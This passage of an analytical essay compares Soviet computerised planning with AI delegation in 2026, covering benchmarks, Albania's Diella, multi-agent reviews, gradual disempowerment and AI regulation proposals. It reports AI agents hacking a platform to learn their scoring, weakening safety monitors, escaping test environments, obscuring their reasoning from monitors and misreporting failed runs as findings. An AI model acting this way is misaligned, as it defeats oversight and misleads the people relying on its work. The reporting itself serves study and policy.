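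The Soviet argument therefore holds, except that people no longer have to write a formula, because a model can act on an instruction such as "catch nearly every case, and tell me if that breaks the budget". But when planners didn't specify how much of one goal to give up for another, the old methods produced an error message, whereas a model produces a plan anyway, and its users may not notice the omission.

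### Figures from the people being judged

Soviet directors padded their requests because the people who read them also set the directors' targets. AI developers are in a similar position, since buyers and investors compare their models by scores on standard tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that developers sometimes train models narrowly to do well on a test. They give this as one reason AI's economic effects seem to lag behind its scores. The other two are that test designers often calibrate the tests against earlier AI systems, and that they favour tasks that are easy to grade.

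The size of the distortion is hard to measure, but one comparison suggests that scores can mislead a buyer. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of an index that combines many tests. When the research group Epoch AI graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Fable scored 17 points higher. Training to the test may not fully explain the gap, because the index and Epoch's tasks also measure different skills.

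AI systems sometimes interfere with their own assessment. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These agents went further than a Soviet director could, since he could pad his own figures but not change Gosplan's calculations.

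Albania is trying to avoid the problem by taking the data from another source. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) describes how its government gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot that the state's National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella's task is to fight corruption in public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama set out the next stage in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would open a virtual file on each firm that bids for a public contract, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer collect certificates from one office after another.

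This is the kind of independent data Gosplan wanted to check its ministries against, and it should work for facts that another office already records. A road builder can't easily invent a tax payment if the figure comes from the tax office. But a bid also contains promises. Suppose the scoring gives ten points for every month a firm takes off the schedule. A builder who needs twelve months can promise eight, win the contract, and explain the delay later. No office has a record of the true construction time, because the road hasn't been built yet. Soviet planners had the same difficulty with a plant's capacity.

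The Soviet argument is therefore weaker for past facts that have an independent record, but it still holds for promises and for anything only the applicant can observe. The registers also shift some of the temptation to cheat from applicants to the officials who keep the records, because a clerk could take a bribe to change an entry that decides a contract.

### Signing for work that nobody has checked

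An official who signed a plan from Glushkov's network would have had to take it largely on trust, because nobody could have checked such a long calculation by hand.

The Albanian plan raises the same difficulty. The government promises that humans will still make the decisions, but in the same speech Rama said that Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids. Specifications can settle a tender before anyone bids. If a contract for resurfacing a road requires a machine of a width that only one local firm owns, that firm is almost certain to win. The official who approves the highest-scoring bid may have very little left to decide.

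Srinivasan and colleagues tested approval directly, though their reviewers were AI agents, not people. Eight coding agents each wrote one part of the sepsis program, and none could finish until a reviewer had approved its part. The researchers tried three arrangements: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the project manager reviewing everyone. They then repeated all three, telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and send back anything that endangered it. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap with the single agent.

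The same thing could happen with people. A reviewer who checks one part of a program can find it correct and still approve a system that sends sepsis patients home. Similarly, a Gossnab official could have correctly approved a delivery to one factory without seeing which factory would go short as a result. But officials differ from AI reviewers in what they know and in what happens to them after a mistake, so the experiment supports the argument only by analogy.

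In one of Epoch's tests, staff asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in October 2026, to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have seen an interesting result. Epoch's researchers caught the mistake because they run such experiments themselves and were looking for errors.

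Approval is therefore not always a formality. It can work when the person could have done the job and has the time to look. Time is likely to run out first. OpenAI said in September that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day that a person worked, The AI Downside reports. If checking a piece of work takes a third as long as doing it, checking all of it would take slightly more than the person's entire day:

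3.1 days of work × 1/3 = 1.03 days of checking

If checking takes a tenth as long, it needs about two and a half hours, which is feasible. How long checking takes depends on the task. A reader can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered, but may need hours to find a wrong assumption in an experiment.

Developers already use other programs to do the checking. OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki conceded that this was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found another weakness, that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

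An office can test whether its officials' approvals are informative by planting errors among the computer's orders. Suppose it mixes 20 wrong orders with 980 good ones. An official who stops 18 of the wrong orders and 30 of the good ones is evidently checking. If another stops 2 of the wrong orders and 98 of the good ones, his approval gives no information about whether an order is right, because he stops a tenth of each kind. He still looks just as independent, since he overrules the computer 100 times.

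The Soviet-era argument holds almost by definition when officials cannot check a result, because their approval then adds nothing. It is less certain how often officials are in that position. The evidence from the AI reviewers and Epoch's careful graders does not show how many mistakes a busy civil servant would catch.

### Who was supposed to notice

In 1986 the mathematician Nikita Moiseyev complained that when a Soviet computer failed, everyone could blame a supplier. His complaint was about who answers for a failure afterwards. Responsibility can also mean noticing a problem and acting before it does harm, and the evidence from 2026 on this is unusually detailed.

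Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know why teams did so much worse than single agents. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. The researchers then compared runs that were alike in these three respects:

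| Runs alike in | Remaining advantage of the single agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 24 points |
| Testing | 18 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 17 points |
| Testing, noticing and trying to fix it | 4 points |

The three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap. In the teams, agents were less likely to run the whole program, and those that saw a problem more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Besides carelessness, one reason is that developers train agents to keep to their instructions. An agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited can also do damage.

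The 84 percent figure deserves some caution. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to label bad runs as showing neglect, though it had to support each label with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

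The better evidence comes from changes the researchers made to the team. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file in the project, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, or by 32 when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone. The document alone added 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they tested the program no more often than before.

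The safety lead could see the whole system and change what was found there, while Soviet users of computed orders often could do neither. A plant manager who noticed a supply order that looked wrong could complain to his ministry but could not correct the norm in Gossnab's files.

Appointing a safety lead does not settle who is to blame when something goes wrong, and Diella's title makes blame harder to assign. A human minister can resign, lose an election or go to prison, but a program cannot, so if Diella scores a bid wrongly, the losing firm must hold somebody else to account. That could be the agency that built it, the official who signed, the companies that supplied the technology, or the prime minister who gave it the rank. When Diella completed its first year in September 2026, prosecutors were investigating the agency that had developed it for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC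 Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency and is not evidence that Diella favoured anyone.

Diella has had little chance to award contracts, because Albania gave the program a minister's title well before it had ministerial work to do. In his speech, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

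Moiseyev's complaint still holds, but it need not always hold. Courts can decide, in advance or afterwards, who must answer for a machine's decisions. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from test environments. By naming the company as the defendant, the state has made clear whom it holds responsible, though no court has yet ruled on whether it is right.

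### What nobody can put into a formula

Danilov-Danilyan thought that management was creative and that computers should do only the auxiliary work. The two Pospelovs argued that no equation could describe a port or a city. On this view, people have to keep the work they cannot formalize.

A developer can train a model on thousands of a dispatcher's past orders without writing a formula or asking him to explain a single order, and the model may pick up habits that he could never have put into words. Dmitry Pospelov tried to capture this knowledge in rules about "near" and "soon".

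AI agents can now complete a small share of freelance projects to a professional standard, even though nobody had written down a formula for any of them. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video, and human judges compare each result with one by a paid professional. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

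OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how AI is changing the company's own research. According to EconoTimes, agents working without human help finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' ability may have risen by more or less than these shares did.

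The differences between tasks fit the Soviet view less well than the totals do. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases at monitoring the training of new models for problems, but in only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing code is highly formal work, while watching a training run seems closer to a foreman's feel for an old machine. If the line between the formal and the informal decided what computers could do, agents should have done better at the coding. The comparison is rough, because the coding tasks may have been harder.

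Epoch's results suggest the opposite. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's ordinary work, including graphics and short research articles. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's house style but produced an overcrowded graph where a human designer had drawn a simple one. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, which Hong and colleagues stress is still a failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of work.

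In the November round, none of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and have trouble identifying the main finding. Danilov-Danilyan would have predicted roughly these weaknesses.

But the boundary between human and machine work keeps moving. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development", which describes the present division of labour without identifying any task that people must always do.

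The argument fails as a claim about what machines can do, because the sepsis programs chose between money and lives in every run. Another reason for leaving some choices to people has always been that those who live with the result should have a say in it.

Learning without formulas also has a drawback that the Pospelovs' method avoided. If a port's dispatchers have for years given the best berths to ships from one favoured company, a model trained on their orders will probably learn to do the same, along with everything useful that they knew. Somebody could find "serve this company first" in a list of written rules and delete it, but in a learned model the preference is spread over billions of numbers, and nobody may suspect it until another company complains.

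### When people decide badly

The human decision was not necessarily good either. The ministry cut the Barnaul factory's computed requests out of habit. A fair comparison is between the program and the officials it would replace, including their delays, favouritism and bribes.

The Albanian government makes this case. Rama promises firms more speed, lower costs and complete transparency, and Ibrahimaj adds the prevention of corruption. Rama also fairly points out that people judge institutions by their failures, since a single failed operation becomes a scandal while 60,000 successful ones a year are not news. Critics of automation should weigh a program's mistakes against its successes.

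His figures support ordinary reform more than they support Diella. In 2012, direct negotiation without open competition accounted for 31 percent of Albania's procurement procedures. By last year the share was 2.4 percent. If these figures are right, Albania removed most of its uncompetitive procedures before any AI system had a part in awarding contracts. There is also a limit to what better scoring could add, because 23 percent of Albanian contracts in 2025 drew only one bid, which left even an honest judge with nothing to compare. The European Union's share was worse, at 32.3 percent.

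A program has an advantage over an official because people can rerun its decisions. An inspector can submit the same bid twice, changing only the firm's name, to see whether the score changes, and can repeat this a thousand times overnight. An official would notice two identical bids, and one who takes bribes would score fairly while he suspected a test. The test works on learned models as well as written rules because it needs only the inputs and results, although a model that detected the test might also behave differently during it.

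But a program's mistakes spread further than one official's. Suppose twenty officials each handle 50 tenders a year and two of them take bribes. At most 100 of the 1,000 tenders are affected, and honest colleagues may notice. If one program scores all 1,000 and has a hidden preference for a firm, it can affect every tender that firm enters. Delegation therefore looks most attractive where human decisions are demonstrably poor, outsiders can test the program repeatedly, and someone can reverse a bad award before construction starts. The testers also have to be independent of the program's makers, and in Albania the agency that made Diella is under investigation.

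## Who gains power when machines decide? Resistance and rivalry, then and now

Poor human decisions are one reason to hand work to a machine, and fear that a rival will do it first is another. That fear spread in Washington in October 1962. On the 15th, John Ford, the head of a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, gave an informal talk at the home of the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara. He told his listeners, who included the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics was a serious threat to Western society. According to Baltic Worlds, he held their attention until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him.

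Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union would gain "a tremendous advantage". He thought self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970. He wrote that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

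When Schlesinger wrote this, Kosygin had not yet told Glushkov to start work on the national network. The alarm was based mainly on what Soviet enthusiasts were promising in print. Even in July 1964, a CIA report based mostly on published Soviet literature rated Soviet research on artificial intelligence about level with American research and predicted that it would advance at least as fast. That was a defensible view of Soviet theoretical work, since Kolmogorov and his colleagues were first-rate mathematicians, but the publications were weak evidence of how many computers the country had.

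The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted more than a hundred new computer centres in one year. It suggested that some might join several thousand others in a national network, a project it called "still at an early stage". Yet in 1967 the country had only 1,470 working computers. The Moscow institute meant to develop the national system eventually built a "network" of two machines, because its own computer was too weak to run the experiments.

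### The panel and the money

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to find out how the two countries compared. Wiesner appointed a panel of leading scientists and economists, which met several times in 1963. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had given his opinion in a letter on 1 November 1962, almost four weeks before Kennedy asked for the study. He judged that Soviet mathematical planning went no further than similar work already under way at American corporations. The Soviets were collecting masses of economic data, he wrote, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. He thought computers might serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

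Wiesner went to see for himself in 1964, and the only modern automated plant he could find bottled champagne.

Herbert Simon, a leading artificial intelligence researcher who took part in the panel's work, recalled that a frightening report would have brought his field all the money it could use for years. Instead, he wrote, the panel told Wiesner that the CIA's document was "a fairy story".

Even so, from 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so generously that Marvin Minsky, one of its leaders, remembered the period as "heaven". The official in charge, J. C. R. Licklider, also worked part-time in Wiesner's office and had collaborated with two of the panel's members. But Licklider had published his ideas about linking people and computers in 1960, and Baltic Worlds cites no document in which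 anyone justified the grants by pointing to Soviet cybernetics. The evidence linking the grants to the scare over Soviet cybernetics is therefore limited to their timing and Licklider's acquaintances. The scare may even have hurt American cybernetics by associating the word with communism. Heinz von Foerster, one of the field's founders, recalled that officials wanted to "chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

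### Did selfish officials protect human control?

The Soviet system was much less monolithic than the 1964 CIA report suggested when it said that decision-making machines would be especially useful to "a relatively monolithic system" such as the Soviet one. The statisticians, the finance minister, the ministries and the army each had their own reasons to block Glushkov's network. In the mid-1960s economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian users. The ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while the economists were getting nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money".

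These refusals left people making the decisions. If the state had built the network and then closed whole departments, as Kitov had proposed in 1959, it would have lost the staff who knew how to plan without it, and returning to human planning after a failure would have been very hard. The officials who blocked the network kept that option open, although hardly any are on record as caring about it.

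But the officials were protecting their own control over everybody else. When a planner cut a family's coal allocation in 1975, the family had no more say than if a program had made the cut. The officials also resisted the wrong thing if their aim was human control. They opposed accurate records of deliveries, which take no decisions away from anyone, because such records expose hidden steel. Garbuzov was happy for a computer to control the lights in a henhouse because nobody in the government had an interest in preventing it.

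Self-interest could easily have led officials to give decisions to machines. Suppose an institute had offered a ministry a closed program that set every factory's allocation without giving reasons. The minister would have had good reasons to accept, since he could have kept his figures from Gosplan and told angry directors that the computer had decided. Yet the program would have reduced human control far more than an open record of deliveries would have.

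Nobody can calculate how much the country lost through the ministries' resistance, because nobody knows how well the network would have worked had it been built. The country did lose the chance to have accurate stock records without automatic orders. A rule could have allowed the records and required a named official to approve and explain each cut. The ministries didn't distinguish between the records and the automatic orders, so their resistance kept out both.

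### Losing control one decision at a time

A Soviet ministry could refuse for twenty years to share its figures and still survive, but a company that insists on slow human approval may lose its customers to one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, builds on this kind of competitive pressure to argue that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by machines.

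Their argument starts from institutions' dependence on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI does more of the work, this dependence weakens. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices count for less when institutions can manage without people. Losing influence in one area then leads to losing it in another, as when firms that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence elections. Kulveit and his co-authors believe that this process could end in an existential catastrophe, even without any single transformative advance in AI.

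In Agapov's 1950 article, the owner of the machines gains the power that the docker loses. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more pessimistic and argues that the owner may lose power too, because a director who often overrules an AI system that is usually right will fall behind a rival who lets it decide.

A simple example shows why firms might do this even if all of them would prefer not to. Two firms use AI to place orders, and each can pay people to approve the orders or save the money and cut its prices. If both stop checking, mistakes eventually cost both of them customers. The figures are one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars:

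| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 10 | 5 |
| Firm drops approval | 12 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 2 million more by dropping approval. The other firm faces the same figures, so both drop it and earn 7 million each, when they could have had 10. A fine can change this, but only if inspectors catch enough offenders:

chance of getting caught × fine > 2 million

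The fine has to be more than 4 million if inspectors catch half of the offenders, and more than 20 million if they catch one in ten.

States face a similar problem when machines would let them act faster in war. Some governments might keep requiring human approval as long as they trusted their rivals to do the same. A false alarm about a rival, like the one in 1962, could be enough to make them drop that requirement.

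### Institutions that adopt slowly

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and his co-authors, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. AI progress depends on chip factories, power stations and investors. People who are losing their jobs or their influence can strike, refuse building permits or vote for a government that will intervene, and any of these could stop the progress that was weakening them. They would have to notice early enough to act while their labour and votes still counted.

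The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that there should be plenty of time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting organizations to change how they work, and the last step is usually slow. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also doubt that competition always punishes caution, since self-driving car companies with poor safety records have fared badly.

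Soviet experience supports the claim that adoption is slow. After twenty years of decrees, most industrial enterprises still had no computerized management system of their own. But it gives less support to the idea that slow adopters keep control. Soviet managers kept control of decisions partly because the computers were unreliable and the data were bad, which are poor safeguards to rely on.

Adoption can also be slow in most places but fast at AI companies, where it matters most. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new model, while an AI company can use the same model for its own research without consulting any other institution, as OpenAI already does. If AI companies hand their own work over to AI first, the caution of hospitals and courts will do little to slow them.

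### Two proposals of 30 November 2026

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed ways to keep people in control of this process. Amodei outlined an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what the compact should cover.

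| | Amodei's outline for a law | Burnham's outline for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally, and report serious incidents | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly |
| Outside checks | Government agencies or licensed bodies test models, and evaluators work inside companies | Independent experts check that developers are managing the risks |
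| Power to intervene | The government can block training, internal use or release | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| Speed | A much stronger model has to wait before it helps to build later ones, and the law moderates the pace of the whole industry | No limit specified |

The waiting period is the most specific of these ideas. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new model do research on improving future ones. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model 76 days to work on its successor, and a 60-day wait leaves it 30. With a 90-day wait, it cannot work on its immediate successor, only on the model after that. Models would still help improve later ones, but testers would have three months to find a model's faults before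 it could pass them on.

The rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to define "significantly". If the threshold were a 20 percent improvement on some scale, a company could release ten models, each 5 percent better than the last. The tenth would be 63 percent better than the model the company started with, but none of the ten would have to wait. Soviet glassworks gamed their targets in much the same way. Comparing each model with the last one that had to wait would prevent this, as long as companies could not also influence the scale.

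Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's own AI Security Institute that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Governments would therefore be agreeing to a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The principle also leaves open which humans should have control, and it would be met even if only three executives could switch off every model. Burnham partly answers this by saying that elected governments should shape the future of AI. But governments will disagree about who gets to decide, so Ilyenkov's point that the man–machine problem is really about relations between people still applies.

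Rivalry limits both plans. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine slower progress at home with tighter controls on selling chips to China. This resembles Schlesinger's argument, but the machines Schlesinger wrote about existed mostly in Soviet articles, while anyone can test the AI models that a rival releases. Governments still know little about unreleased models, which could lead to another false alarm.

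### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. His reasoning is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If tests and reports cost $20 million a year, they take a thousandth of the income of a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the income of a start-up with sales of $40 million.

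This would depend on whom the law covers. Amodei is proposing rules for the most advanced models, and a law could exempt a business that adapts a small model for its own accounts. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The law would have to cover small models to address those dangers, and it would then impose the costs Sacks describes.

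A speed limit could help the leading company even if compliance cost nothing, because the leader stays ahead when every company slows equally. When Amodei made his first appeal in September, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei says in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that doesn't comply can put the public at risk. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January, which sets it back if its competitors carry on, though the explanation for the delay is the company's own.

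A leaked draft bill gives critics better evidence of self-interest. Anthropic had shown it to members of Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws on AI and let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that gradually took over decisions, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, would never have met this test, because the disaster would not be imminent at any point.

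Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy for its competitors. Hashim (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, and that its ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said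 after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

Amodei's November outline goes further, since it would let the government block any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". This would catch slower dangers but also give officials wide discretion, so he asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Company interests may well have shaped both documents. That is a reason to check who benefits from each clause, but it doesn't show that the waiting period or the outside tests are a bad idea. Garbuzov, for example, had selfish reasons to oppose OGAS but was right that its returns were uncertain.

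### Who checks the evaluators

Both proposals depend on outsiders who can find out what a company is doing. Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still have had a reason to go easy on a company, because it could replace them the next year if they reported a serious fault. A regulator could instead collect the fees from all the companies and choose the evaluators itself.

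The regulator would then need watching too. The state funds Britain's AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need to please a company to survive. But the government it serves also hopes that AI will bring growth, and Burnham's new Cabinet committee must both promote the technology and manage its dangers. Gosplan was in a comparable position when it judged how well the country was carrying out Gosplan's own plans.

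Adding evaluators helps only if they have separate sources of information. Suppose each of two teams misses a certain fault 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 9 percent of the time. But if both teams work from the company's activity records, and those records leave out the runs in which the fault appears, both will miss it every time.

That is why Amodei's proposal to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" matters more than the number of evaluators. An evaluator with this access can watch a training run, question the engineers and compare what they say with the files. A company can still decide which systems keep records, unless the law specifies this too. The Central Statistical Administration had a similar advantage in 1964, because ministers who doubted Starovsky's assurances had to rely largely on figures his agency had collected.
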